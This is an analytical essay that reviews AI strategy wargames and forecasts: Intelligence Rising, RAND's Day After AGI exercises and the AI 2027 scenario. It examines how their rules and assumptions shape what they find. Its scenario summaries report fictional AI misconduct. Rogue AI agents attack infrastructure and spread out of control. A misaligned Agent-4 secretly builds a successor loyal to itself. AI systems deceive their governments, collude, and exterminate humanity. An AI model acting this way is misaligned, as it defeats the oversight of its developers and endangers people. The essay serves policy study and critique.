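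Teams also tended to divide along national lines. The Chinese government and Tencent players often spent most of the game planning together at the same table, although nobody had told them to. American companies usually sided with the US government too, but they bargained for favourable regulation in return and acted without its knowledge much more often than Tencent did.

In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. These attacks were mostly digital, but some games ended in conventional war and a few in the use of nuclear weapons. Fighting never improved the ending. It killed people, destroyed data centres and safety research, and gave the survivors a reason to rush. Taiwan came up often because it makes most of the advanced chips that AI needs. In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded to seize its chip factories. This slowed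 Western companies but did not usually decide the race.

### Pausing early and deploying late

In the games the three facilitators observed, no team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns. The facilitators explicitly offered this choice in almost every game, often to players who knew the risks well and had argued for safety all session.

That finding applies only to the last step. Some groups paused earlier, before anyone had reached AGI, to check the safety of existing systems. The facilitators report that these pauses often prevented a catastrophe, but describe them as perhaps less realistic. The games therefore do not show that people refuse to slow down AI.

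The two decisions come with very different incentives. A team that pauses in the second turn still has most of the game left and can use the time for safety research. A team that waits in the last turn gives up a win within reach, perhaps to a rival who is about to roll, and may have no later turn in which the caution pays off. The online game described above supports this reading, because China delayed its final system for years only after it had beaten the other teams and had no one left to race. Real leaders may face similar pressure, but they have no scheduled final turn.

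### What the rules favour

Several of the recurring patterns have a source in the rules or in the way that facilitators apply them.

| Reported pattern | Rule or ruling that favours it |
|---|---|
| Governments respond too late | Companies race ahead and create problems unless governments act early |
| China's strategy is steadier than America's | The American team faces an election every two turns; the study describes no equivalent for China |
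| China nationalises companies more easily | American attempts must pass extra checks that represent Congress or the courts |
| Treaties break down | The facilitator asks each party in secret whether it will comply or defect |
| The side that is behind attacks | A rival that safely builds AGI wins the game |
| Races end badly | Each deployed system needs its own safety roll, and one failure spoils the ending |

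Most of these rules have a sensible basis. The United States holds elections, and its courts could block a nationalisation. But if the rules make American policy less stable, a finding that it was less stable mostly repeats the designers' view. The facilitators are open about having designed the game so that companies would outrun passive governments (the first row), which they then observed in most games.

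The last row can be calculated without playing the game. Suppose each system has an 80% chance of being safe. If one team deploys, the world survives 80% of the time. With two teams the figure is 0.8², or 64%, and with three it is 51%. The 80% is invented, but for any figure between zero and 100%, the danger grows with the number of teams that deploy. A designer who thought a second AI system could help contain a faulty first one would write a different rule, and races in that game would look safer.

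The victory conditions matter most when a team is deciding whether to attack. A team that expects its rival to build AGI this turn will lose if it does nothing, and will also lose if it attacks and causes a global disaster. An attack with even a small chance of success is therefore the best move for anyone who plays only to win. A real government would see an enormous difference between a rival's dominance and a nuclear war. Players do not always play for points, and the designers ask them to behave as their characters would. Still, one of the American players in the online game realised too late that they should have preferred another team's victory to everyone losing, and asked for a version in which all the teams could win together.

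The facilitators call the game implicitly zero-sum. They built it on their belief that radically transformative AI would probably give its first owner a decisive advantage, or that states would at least expect it to. If AGI gave its owner only a few extra points of budget and rivals could catch up a turn later, the losing side would have much less reason to attack. The study does not report running the game both ways to test how much the results depend on this assumption, which is the game's most important.

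The choice of teams raises a similar problem. Early free-form games included other actors, and the facilitators found that those without advanced AI or authority over it had few options and rarely changed the outcome. They give this as a reason for having only a few teams. But in those games the facilitator decided how much each actor could achieve, so the result is not independent evidence that Europe, for example, would have little influence.

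Other patterns more plausibly come from the players. No rule required the Chinese teams to sit together or anyone to steal model weights, although the rules made theft possible and advantageous. Even these choices may reflect what Western players believe about China, or what people who follow AI policy have read about espionage.

### Later versions

The designers changed the game substantially in 2023 by adding a "policy tree" based on newer research into how governments could regulate the most advanced AI. They excluded games with this feature from the 43, so the study doesn't compare games with and without it. One of the study's criticisms is that government teams lacked imagination and proposed few effective regulations, but players in the 43 games had to invent a law in less than half an hour and had only two policy actions. This finding would be more convincing if teams with a policy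 tree did no better, whereas earlier and better regulation by those teams would mean that the format was partly responsible.

A British charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, took over the game's assets and intellectual property in 2024. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* describes an early 2025 version with cards and dice, in which teams may play companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. The facilitators had admitted that their older games focused on Alphabet and Microsoft while start-ups were building many of the best systems, a weakness this version addresses. The charity also produced Science 2030, a separate role-playing game about the next five years of AI in scientific research. SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026) advertised a session on it with speakers from Google DeepMind and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

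### Progress set fast on purpose

The designers made AI advance faster in the game than in their own median estimates so that players would leave thinking that progress might be quicker than they had expected. The faster pace also let them keep present-day politics in the game, since players would have to imagine the governments and alliances of 2060 if AGI took until then.

In 2020, Avin and colleagues described rapid progress as an assumption that was "in no way certain", and wrote that they stressed this in every debrief, the discussion after the game. They gave two further reasons for assuming it. Role-play is best suited to large and uncertain changes, and decision-makers need to prepare if transformative AI might arrive within decades.

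By 2024, the fast setting looked more accurate than the designers' original estimates. ChatGPT had appeared, AI products had spread quickly, and professional forecasters had underestimated progress on several tests of AI ability. The facilitators wrote that, "to our chagrin", they were surprised by how accurate the sped-up pace was. They had meant the order of technologies in the tree to be fairly realistic, but not the speed.

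To validate the game against later events, the designers would have had to write down in 2020 which real systems would count as each level of the tree, and by what date, so that those events could prove them wrong. Without such a list, the fact that the events came after the design isn't enough, because someone looking back from 2024 can choose the comparison that fits. A match is also easier to find because the pace varies between runs, depending on dice and on how teams use their talent.

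The designers also chose the number for its effect on players, so even if it proves accurate, that is no reason to trust their forecasting. It is fair to conclude that their median estimates were too slow and that a faster assumption was worth exploring. Even a proper test of speed would cover only the part of the tree that the world had reached by 2024. It would not show whether the top level gives its owner dominance, or whether a rival would go to war over it.

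### Why the facilitators came to fear war more

The facilitators report that running the games made them much more worried about a race, especially about direct military conflict over AI. They also became more willing to accept a Chinese victory if an agreement protected the independence of Western states, because they considered that outcome far better than a global catastrophe.

Part of this change rests on the argument that a state may see an attack as self-defence if it believes its rival's AI will permanently end its independence, even if the rival has taken great care over safety. Work on safety alone might therefore not prevent a war, and states may need to promise in advance to respect one another's autonomy. The game may have helped the facilitators find this argument, but anyone can assess it without playing. Whether it applies depends on what real leaders believe about AGI, which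 the games cannot show.

The frequency of attacks is weaker support because the facilitators wrote the victory conditions, ruled on which attacks would work and sometimes influenced what players considered, as the private call in the online game shows. The evidence of how often attacks happened also relies on the facilitators' memories. The evidence about China has a further weakness. Players tended to portray China as a careful developer of AI, but most of them were Western and many already cared about AI safety, so the portrayal may reflect their own views more than those of China's leaders.

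Repeated experience can also change how a risk feels without adding information about it. The facilitators write that the games made the uncertainty more "visceral". Their views may also have changed because of other events in the same four years, such as the arrival of ChatGPT and growing American concern about Chinese AI. The study has no comparison group of similar researchers who did not run games, so it cannot show how much of the change came from the game. The facilitators' greater fear of war may be justified, but the 43 games support it less than a reader might expect from so many.

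### The case for the game as teaching

These objections matter less if the purpose is to teach. A pilot's simulator can include more engine failures than real flights do, because the trainee is there to practise, not to estimate how often engines fail. Intelligence Rising lets people practise decisions that few of them will have thought through, such as whether to trust a treaty they cannot verify. They see good intentions fail because another team wants something else. They also learn that computing power and security are important, often after losing both.

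The American player from the online game described spending two minutes in shock as the treaty collapsed, and said that this gave them a feeling for how such mistakes happen for the first time. That feeling is hard to get from a policy paper. The format also lets professionals discuss ideas that might seem too speculative at work.

The debrief should help players separate the game's lessons from the effects of its design. Facilitators reveal what was hidden, explain that the timeline was fast and ask players to record where they disagree with a ruling. It would help to discuss the victory conditions too. Otherwise, players may think the game taught them that AGI makes its owner dominant, when this was a rule they accepted at the start.

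The distinction can also be lost when results are reported publicly. Axios reported that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition. Gruetzemacher told the outlet that he wanted to show the game to the Trump administration to help it realise that some coordination on AI development is necessary. That may be good advice, but a game designed to persuade players of a view cannot also confirm it.

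It is unclear how much the game changes players. The facilitators believe it can change their beliefs substantially, but describe this as an impression formed during and just after play. CSER reports that the team surveys players before and after the game, and the 2025 study mentions a separate evaluation, using surveys and interviews, that had not yet been published.

Research on other formats suggests that a single session can change people's views of AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard about a book warning of human extinction from AI. Their median estimate of the risk from unimpeded development rose from 50% to 70%. Among attendees who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while no self-described expert raised theirs and 20% lowered it. The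 audience had chosen to attend, and findings from a talk may not apply to a game. But if Intelligence Rising works in a similar way, it will influence newcomers most, and they are the least able to distinguish established facts from the designers' assumptions.

A closer parallel is *Eternagram* (2024), a study of a text adventure about climate change. Players' attitudes after the game correlated with those they had shown while playing, but their attitudes three weeks earlier did not. The researchers concluded that players had moved towards the outlook of the game's world. However, the second survey was much closer in time to the play than the first, which could explain some of the correlation. Players' attitudes were also broadly stable between the two surveys.

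Randomly assigning groups to two versions of Intelligence Rising would show more clearly whether its rules make players more fearful of war. Building AGI would win the game in one version, as it does now, and bring a modest lead that rivals could close in the other. Players would estimate the risk of a US–China war over AI before the game, immediately afterwards and six months later. If their estimates rose only in the first version, the rule that AGI brings victory would explain the increase.

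## RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises: a crisis put to officials

In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, a group of cabinet-level officials, and advise the president on an AI crisis. The exercises have no dice, scoring or winner. In Intelligence Rising, a team wins if it safely builds AGI, whereas RAND's exercises leave the players to debate how much being first would matter.

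RAND calls the programme behind these exercises Infinite Potential. In October 2025, RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios over the previous year, with more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per two-hour run. By 2026 the number of runs had reached the hundreds, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*.

### A committee meeting in two turns

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the format. Ten to 16 people take part and need not prepare. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. Each player takes a post on the committee and represents that post's interests, but does not have to stick to them or imitate anyone who has held the job.

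In the first turn, an expert briefs the committee on intelligence reports and public information about the crisis, and answers questions. The players discuss what the United States should try to achieve and consider several courses of action, which the exercise presents as the work of their staffs. In the second turn, the expert describes how the crisis has developed, usually for the worse, and the players revisit their first advice. Some groups then "backcast", working backwards from the crisis to ask what could have prevented it or limited the damage.

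RAND writes both turns in advance, so the second is the same whatever the committee recommends in the first. If the players advise a military alert or a call to Beijing, nobody has to decide whether it works. This prevents facilitators' beliefs from determining what succeeds, as they did in Intelligence Rising, but it also means the exercise cannot show whether the advice would have helped.

A note-taker records the discussion. RAND analysts watch several runs, then use the notes to identify the key issues on which the players' advice depended, the capabilities they lacked, and the "playbooks", or prepared plans, they wanted. The exercise is short so that RAND can repeat it with many kinds of people. Smith and colleagues considered this variety valuable because nobody knows in advance which kinds of experience will matter in an AGI crisis.

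### Thirty years of "Day After" exercises

RAND first used the method to study nuclear weapons. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes exercises for the US Air Force in which teams had to respond to nuclear attacks on the United States, its allies or other countries.

Two years later, RAND applied the method to attacks on computer networks. It ran the exercise six times between January and June 1995 (Molander, Riddile and Wilson 1996, *Strategic Information Warfare*). Senior officials and people from the telecommunications and information industries responded to an imagined war, set around 2000, in which Iran threatened Saudi Arabia and fought the United States and its allies.

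Much of what those players said would fit an AI exercise today. They worried that the government could not distinguish an attack from an accident or work out who was responsible. They wanted one office close to the president in charge, an assessment of the country's weak points, and closer work with industry. They also liked the idea of a "minimum essential information infrastructure", a core of systems, procedures and laws that would keep the country running during an attack. But the designers had introduced this idea in the exercise.

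Molander and colleagues found no consensus among players on how serious the threat was, but players' opinions almost always shifted in the same direction during play, apparently towards greater concern. The researchers likewise found more hard problems the longer they worked on the subject. Longer study may have given everyone a more accurate view, but spending two hours imagining a disaster might also make it seem more serious.

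### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports six runs of a scenario about a race to AGI. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company says it has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for direct government support.

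Players had to judge whether China's timetable was technically possible and whether the American company had built what it claimed. They wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly. They also debated what was holding American companies back, and often recommended more capital and looser energy regulation. Some suggested giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

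Players disagreed more sharply about China. Those who believed that AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, and were willing to bypass the government's usual procedures to get it. Views about that advantage also affected how seriously players considered measures that might help American AI but destabilize relations with China. Players who worried more about the danger of AI to humanity than about falling behind leaned towards an understanding with China, even if it meant giving up some American advantage. The others wanted to speed up American development or hold back China's.

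How players defined AGI also affected how much time they thought they had, and therefore what they thought the government could do. A player who takes the company's announcement to mean that superhuman AI is weeks away will probably give different advice from one who sees another good product that will take years to be adopted. The two could argue about China policy for some time before realizing that they disagree about what AGI means.

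### Robot Insurgency

In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks take place around the world, and nobody knows who is behind them. A week later, in the second turn, investigators trace the attack to AI agents that no one controls. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. Their motives are unknown, and they do not communicate.

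Smith and colleagues report four runs. In all of them, the players' advice depended heavily on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | What players thought the response would require |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it |
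| A rogue AI agent | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading |

The government could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have reached, and planning how to disable dangerous machines. Because they feared further attacks, players leaned towards more aggressive responses, even disruptive ones.

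By the second turn, every group wanted to strike back at the agents but did not know how. Suggestions ranged from cutting off an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. Every group thought that cooperation with China was vital and that a private channel for discussing rogue AI, set up before any crisis, would help. In the two runs that discussed the public's role, players disagreed about whether civilians should help by destroying machines that might be infected. Some saw this as civil defence, while others feared that people would smash equipment needed for the recovery.

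### Who played the officials

The list of players shows that many of the "officials" in Robot Insurgency were research analysts.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
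| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Only 17 of the 50 players had government experience that RAND counted in the first two categories, and 11 of those 17 played in the same run. The third run had one former or current staff member and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. Smith and colleagues write that two groups included principals with direct experience of the committee's roles and that the other two mixed former principals with analysts, but their table lists no principals in the third group.

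The government players were well placed to judge how Washington works. They included political appointees, civil servants, military officers and former deputy secretaries. RAND invited people from the departments of War (formerly Defense), State, the Treasury and Commerce, and from the intelligence agencies. It began with offices that dealt with AI policy, then added agencies that AGI might affect, and then people recommended by earlier invitees or its own AI experts. It also invited policymakers who had shown an interest in AI.

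This is a sensible way to find people with useful things to say, but it probably produces a committee that knows and cares more about AI than a real one would. Officials such as the treasury secretary are not chosen for their interest in AI. A real committee might spend its first half hour doubting that AI could do any of this, or might settle on a familiar explanation, such as a Chinese attack.

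The mixed groups do help show whether findings depend on government experience. Several probably do not, because they appeared in all four runs, including the one with only government players and the one made up almost entirely of analysts. Either people with very different backgrounds independently saw the same needs, or the scenario led them all to the same conclusions.

### A wish for more capability

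RAND asks, second, which capabilities the players in each discussion wished they had and, third, which playbooks they needed. Almost any serious crisis would produce answers to both questions. Smith and colleagues list seven main capabilities and five playbooks, from reliable identification of an attacker to rules for fighting an AI agent.

The setting makes a shortage even more likely. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months ahead, in a world whose politics, technology and weak points have otherwise changed little. RAND chose this period because AI is improving fast and because a familiar world suits players who arrive without preparation. But this gives the attackers AI agents that can take over factories across the world, while the defenders have roughly today's tools. In reality, network defenders would also have benefited from some of the progress that produced such agents. In every run, at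 least some players argued that defending against AI-enabled attacks would probably require AI as well.

The severity of the second turn has a similar effect. Many players said the agents had already spread so far that an effective response might be nearly impossible, and concluded that the United States had to build its capabilities before the crisis. If the scenario had confined the agents to a single data centre, preparation would have looked less important and a quick response more useful. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they chose to emphasise loss of control because the possible harm is so large, although it is unclear what form it would take.

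Some of the players' requests also resemble the material they received. In RAND's summary of the first turn, the government is already considering whether to shut down digital systems and looking at military options to deter hostile states. Players then asked for better ways to shut down systems and deter hostile states. The attacker's identity is also the central uncertainty in the summary, so the demand for faster attribution nearly restates the problem.

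The players also have no budget, so they can ask for backup systems for finance, food and health care without giving up anything else. An idea can reach the final list with little support. For example, secure communications is one of the seven capabilities, though it came up in only one of four runs. Note-takers also record needs that players imply but don't state. This is useful for collecting ideas, but it gives the analysts a good deal of freedom to decide what the players wanted.

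Other versions of the exercise produced similar lists. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. They also wanted more intelligence work and closer monitoring of who was acquiring such weapons. In Cyber Surprise, another of the nine scenarios, the committee faces a cyber shock.

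*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes exercises that used this method with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, who played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals exploit FlowGPT, a fictional AI model from a developer funded by the players' own government. In the second turn, an equally capable model appears that anyone can download, so pressure on FlowGPT's developer no longer solves the problem. The officials wanted agreed thresholds for declaring a crisis, reviews of cyber defences, an independent ability to evaluate AI models and better information from developers.

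The overlap between these lists and the one from 1995 could mean that governments have neglected the same weaknesses for 30 years. It could also mean that people who spend two hours in an imaginary emergency, answering similar questions, tend to ask for better information, stronger infrastructure and a plan. Telling these explanations apart would require a comparison, such as a scenario in which existing tools are good enough. If players in that scenario still asked for many new capabilities, it would suggest that the requests come more from the format than from the crisis.

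RAND has proposed a more practical comparison, in which players in future runs of Robot Insurgency may start with the ability to identify an attacker quickly or with better-protected infrastructure. This would help show whether having a capability changes the committee's advice or only leads it to ask for another. It would not show whether the capability works, because the scenario's author would decide that.

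The exercise format puts players under pressure to act, but they can still reject a drastic measure. In 1995, players broadly agreed that shutting down an infrastructure would not be an effective defence, and some doubted that it was even possible. Thirty years later, every Robot Insurgency group wanted to shut down systems that might be infected. This does not prove that official opinion has changed, because the new scenario, with cars and robots killing people, gave players stronger reasons for a shutdown.

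### What the disagreements reveal

The players' disagreements are more informative than the lists. Everyone in a run hears the same briefing, so when two players in Two Moonshots recommend opposite policies towards China, the difference must come from the beliefs they arrived with, the roles they played or the discussion itself.

The exercise is useful to a government because it can show which facts would change officials' advice. Suppose the committee splits between a crash programme and talks with Beijing, and the supporters of the crash programme all assume that a 12-month lead in AGI would last for decades. Evidence that rivals could catch up within a year would undermine much of their case. The government would have good reason to study that question before a crisis, even if the exercise did nothing to answer it. A list of desired equipment is much less useful for deciding what to study.

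Robot Insurgency yields a similar insight about attribution. Players were bound to want to know who had attacked, since the designers had hidden it, but the design did not guarantee they would find that the possible answers led to incompatible policies. A planner can conclude that acting early against China could destroy the cooperation needed a week later, and that the government should identify in advance which first steps are safe under every explanation.

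Even where players' beliefs and advice are linked, the beliefs may not have led to the advice. A player who has wanted a tougher policy on China for years may find a lasting first-mover advantage convincing because it supports that policy. If so, a player who saw evidence against the advantage would give the same advice for a different reason. RAND could test this by telling some groups that a lead would be short and others that it would last. CSIS similarly varied what its players knew about a rival's AI.

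The runs are also hard to compare because Smith and colleagues made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action after each one to sharpen the discussion. Molander and colleagues did the same in 1995. This makes sense when designers are still exploring a problem, since a confusing briefing wastes a two-hour session. But if the fourth group behaves differently from the first, the reason may be the new wording, the players or chance.

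### Preparedness and prediction

Girven writes that the goal is "not prediction but preparedness", and the Robot Insurgency report mostly keeps to this. Smith and colleagues attribute wishes to participants, often give the number of runs in which an idea came up, and warn that their list of capabilities is not exhaustive. They set the attack in late 2025 or early 2026, less than the stated 12 to 18 months after the runs began in spring 2025. The scenario's date has passed without such an attack, but this does not count against the exercise, because RAND never said one was likely.

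Girven makes stronger claims in other passages, describing the runs as a "growing empirical base" for understanding how people reason about AGI and saying that they reveal "how decision quality changes as the pace of technology accelerates". To learn that, RAND would need a measure of decision quality and runs in which technology moves at different speeds, and the standard format has neither. A group that agrees quickly in the second turn may have made a better decision or a worse one.

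The newest report, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026), covers 26 runs of two scenarios about economic and social disruption. It opens by claiming that such disruption "could outpace every tool the government currently has to respond". This is not quite a forecast, but the games did not test every tool. They collected the opinions of players, who warned in nearly every run that AGI could displace workers very quickly. The report's abstract describes capabilities that "participants believe necessary", while a shorter description on RAND's website calls them "needed", so a reader who sees only the website would mistake the players' opinion for an established requirement.

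Preparedness also requires some prediction. Smith and colleagues expect American policy on AGI to develop mainly through crises and specific incidents, which is a forecast, and the whole programme rests on it. A government that wants to act on the results also has to decide which crises deserve its money. In the simplest case, a preparation is worth paying for if

p × L > C

where p is the probability that the crisis happens while the preparation is in place, L is the damage that it would then prevent and C is its cost. Suppose that a backup communications network costs $5 billion and would prevent $500 billion of damage in an attack like the one in Robot Insurgency. It is worth building if the chance of such an attack during the network's life is above 1%. These figures are invented. An exercise can help officials think of the network, but it does not supply any of the three numbers.

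Some preparations would help in many crises, so they depend less on a forecast. RAND plans to look for capabilities and playbooks that recur across its scenarios, which is a good way to find candidates. However, RAND uses the same questions to analyze its notes from every scenario, so recurrence alone is not strong evidence that a capability would be useful.

Seven months before the first exercise report, a RAND witness had already told lawmakers that the government should prepare for contingencies, including a loss of control over AI. The testimony, on RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, was given in March 2025 (The Washington Times, 2025). The advice may well be right, but the exercises are weak independent support for it, because RAND designed them on the assumption that the country needed contingency plans and then asked what those plans should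 contain.

### Effects on policy

RAND presents the games as a way to test strategies and inform policy, but neither its page about them nor the Robot Insurgency report names a policy, budget or emergency plan that an exercise changed. The programme's influence is unknown, since such changes might be hard to see from outside. Contingency plans are often secret, and an official who played in 2025 might remember a useful question in a real crisis without mentioning RAND.

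Events that resemble the players' recommendations are weak evidence that the exercises had influence. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event, most likely a cyberattack. OpenAI confirmed that it runs preparedness exercises. Curi also describes a bipartisan bill that would require a kill switch on advanced AI. This sounds like the shutdown capability that RAND's players wanted, although they were mostly concerned with cars, robots and infrastructure. Curi does not connect the bill or the companies' planning to RAND, and people had proposed ways to switch off dangerous AI long before these exercises.

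Curi's account does support RAND's expectation that a crisis will drive policy. According to Curi, company executives see no chance of regulation passing now, but want to shape the laws that Washington would turn to after a first catastrophe. If they are right, plans that companies, RAND or Congress write in advance could have unusual influence in the weeks after an attack.

RAND had a client for its 1995 exercises, which supported a board that the secretary of defense had just set up to develop national goals for information warfare. RAND started the AGI exercises on its own initiative and pays for them with its own income and money from donors such as Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn. RAND states that donors have no influence over the findings. This arrangement leaves RAND free to choose unlikely or unwelcome scenarios, but it also means that no government department has committed to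 using the results.

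## AI 2027: a written forecast and the exercise built on it

Unlike RAND's exercises, which RAND presents as preparation, *AI 2027* is an attempt to predict, and it states that its goal is accuracy. The scenario was published in April 2025 by AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts the development of AI. It describes, often month by month, how AI could overtake people at every intellectual task by the end of 2027. Its writers include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, who tops the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting platform. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it livelier.

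AI 2027 draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Its authors wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They also run an exercise based on the scenario, in which AI advances at the same pace.

### The story up to October 2027

The leading American company in the scenario, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, are fictional. In late 2025, OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research, hoping to outrun both China and its American competitors. In mid-2026, China's leader, who had previously distrusted software companies, starts to nationalise Chinese AI research. The best researchers gradually join a collective led by DeepCent, and China builds a huge, well-guarded data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

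In AI 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2 in February 2027. The American president retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little immediate damage because China has cut its main site off from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan. By August, the White House has tightened chip controls, drawn up plans to take other companies' data centres for OpenBrain, and asked the Pentagon to plan strikes on Chinese data centres. China wants an arms-control treaty because it fears losing the race, but its approaches to American diplomats produce no agreement.

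By September, OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research. It is also misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones its developers tried to give it. The company's safety team finds signs of this but no proof, and a whistle-blower leaks the team's memo in October. A committee of company leaders and officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while DeepCent is only two months behind.

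### Two votes, two endings

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 secretly designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4 rather than OpenBrain. China, three months behind, offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the president refuses because America is winning. AI systems then manage an arms build-up on both sides. In 2029 they negotiate a peace deal that serves only themselves, and in 2030 their joint successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

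In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, builds a weaker model whose reasoning people can read, and loses its lead. To restore that lead, the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over private industry, to close the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. In December 2027, diplomats consider a pause, a joint research project and an international inspectorate, but neither government wants to be seen to give in, so they adopt none of these. The two countries' AI systems do not negotiate a treaty until July 2028, and the Chinese system secretly betrays China in the process. Around 2030, a bloodless coup brings down the Chinese Communist Party, and countries join a world government that the United States controls.

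AI Futures Project wrote the race ending first, because it seemed the most plausible course of events, and then looked for the most likely way for people to stay in control from the same starting point. The group does not recommend the choices in either ending, although it thinks slowing down is better than racing.

The endings differ greatly for humanity but much less in how they treat diplomacy. China catches up once but never leads. No treaty negotiated by people succeeds. Two other treaties do, and each involves at least one AI system that is deceiving its own government. These events are the authors' choices, so they are not evidence of whether Beijing would accept or keep a real agreement. The authors also chose to include a Chinese crash programme, which conflicts with Chan's testimony that Chinese policymakers want AI as a general-purpose technology.

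Later work by the project varies some of these choices. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (Veld, 2026) gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors only one month behind, because several companies seemed to be contending for the lead at the start of 2026. This is a useful change to try, but it is less controlled than a sensitivity analysis. A writer who changes one assumption must also invent everything that follows, so it is hard to say how much of a new ending comes from the change.

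### Where the numbers come from

AI Futures Project considers its forecast much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterwards. Until then, "AI 2027" mostly extends past trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. In 2027, AI's effect on its own development becomes large, and the group had to guess how large. It thinks the changes described for that year could plausibly happen five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

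| Quantity in the forecast | Main basis |
|---|---|
| Length of task that AI could handle up to early 2025 | Measurements |
| Computing power for training in 2025 and 2026 | Extrapolation |
| China's share of the world's AI computing power | The authors' estimate |
| Length of task that marks a superhuman coder | Judgement; the two main forecasters chose 1.5 months and ten years |
| How quickly growth in task length accelerates | Judgement, with some conceptual arguments |
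| How much AI speeds up AI research in 2027 | Judgement, partly worked out with a model |
| The theft, the failed diplomacy and the committee's vote | Story choices, informed by exercises |

AI 2027 is most concrete about computing power. It puts the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and OpenBrain's new data centres allow a training run of 10²⁸. AI 2027 calls this a thousand times more, though its own figures give 500 times.

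AI 2027 estimates that smuggled, older and Chinese-made chips give China about 12% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026. By August 2027 its share is 10%, against 20% for OpenBrain and 70% for all American companies together. This gap explains why China steals a model, why it still falls behind and why it wants a treaty. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's share rises to 50%, five times China's, so the United States can pause to fix its AI and still win. If China had 25%, the advantage would be only two to one, and the same pause might look much more dangerous to Washington.

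### How long a task can AI do?

AI 2027 forecasts a superhuman coder in March 2027, defined as an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at an AGI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. This date matters most because the rest of the story follows from it.

The main evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures how long skilled people take to complete tasks, mostly in software, and finds the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. According to AI 2027's summary of METR's early results, this length doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that.

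The choice between these two rates makes a large difference. In March 2025, the best models could handle tasks of about one hour. A work-month is 167 hours, and the number of doublings from one hour to 167 is

log₂(167) ≈ 7.4

At seven months each, these take about 52 months and end in mid-2029. At four months each, they take just under 30 months and end in late summer 2027. Forecasts with the same starting point and target can therefore differ by almost two years, depending on whether the forecaster trusts the longer record or the recent one.

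METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* now provides a partial check. In November 2026, it put the best public models at up to 27 hours, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Twenty months after March 2025, the seven-month trend would have given about 7 hours and the four-month trend 32 hours, so the four-month trend, which reflected the recent record, was closer. At METR's latest rate, models would reach a work-month, another 2.6 doublings, in about September 2027. However, METR obtained the 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The start and end of the comparison therefore come from different tests, and the change of tasks could account for some of the apparent growth, or for a shortfall in it.

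These results support fast progress but not the scenario's date. The timelines model behind *AI 2027* measures the length of tasks that an AI completes 80% of the time, and by that standard the best models managed only about 15 minutes in March 2025. In the scenario, AI completes tasks that take people years, at the same 80% reliability, by March 2027. Doubling every four months would raise 15 minutes to only 16 hours in those two years. Reaching two work-years, or about 4,000 hours, would take 14 doublings, about one every seven weeks, so the date depends on the trend becoming much steeper.

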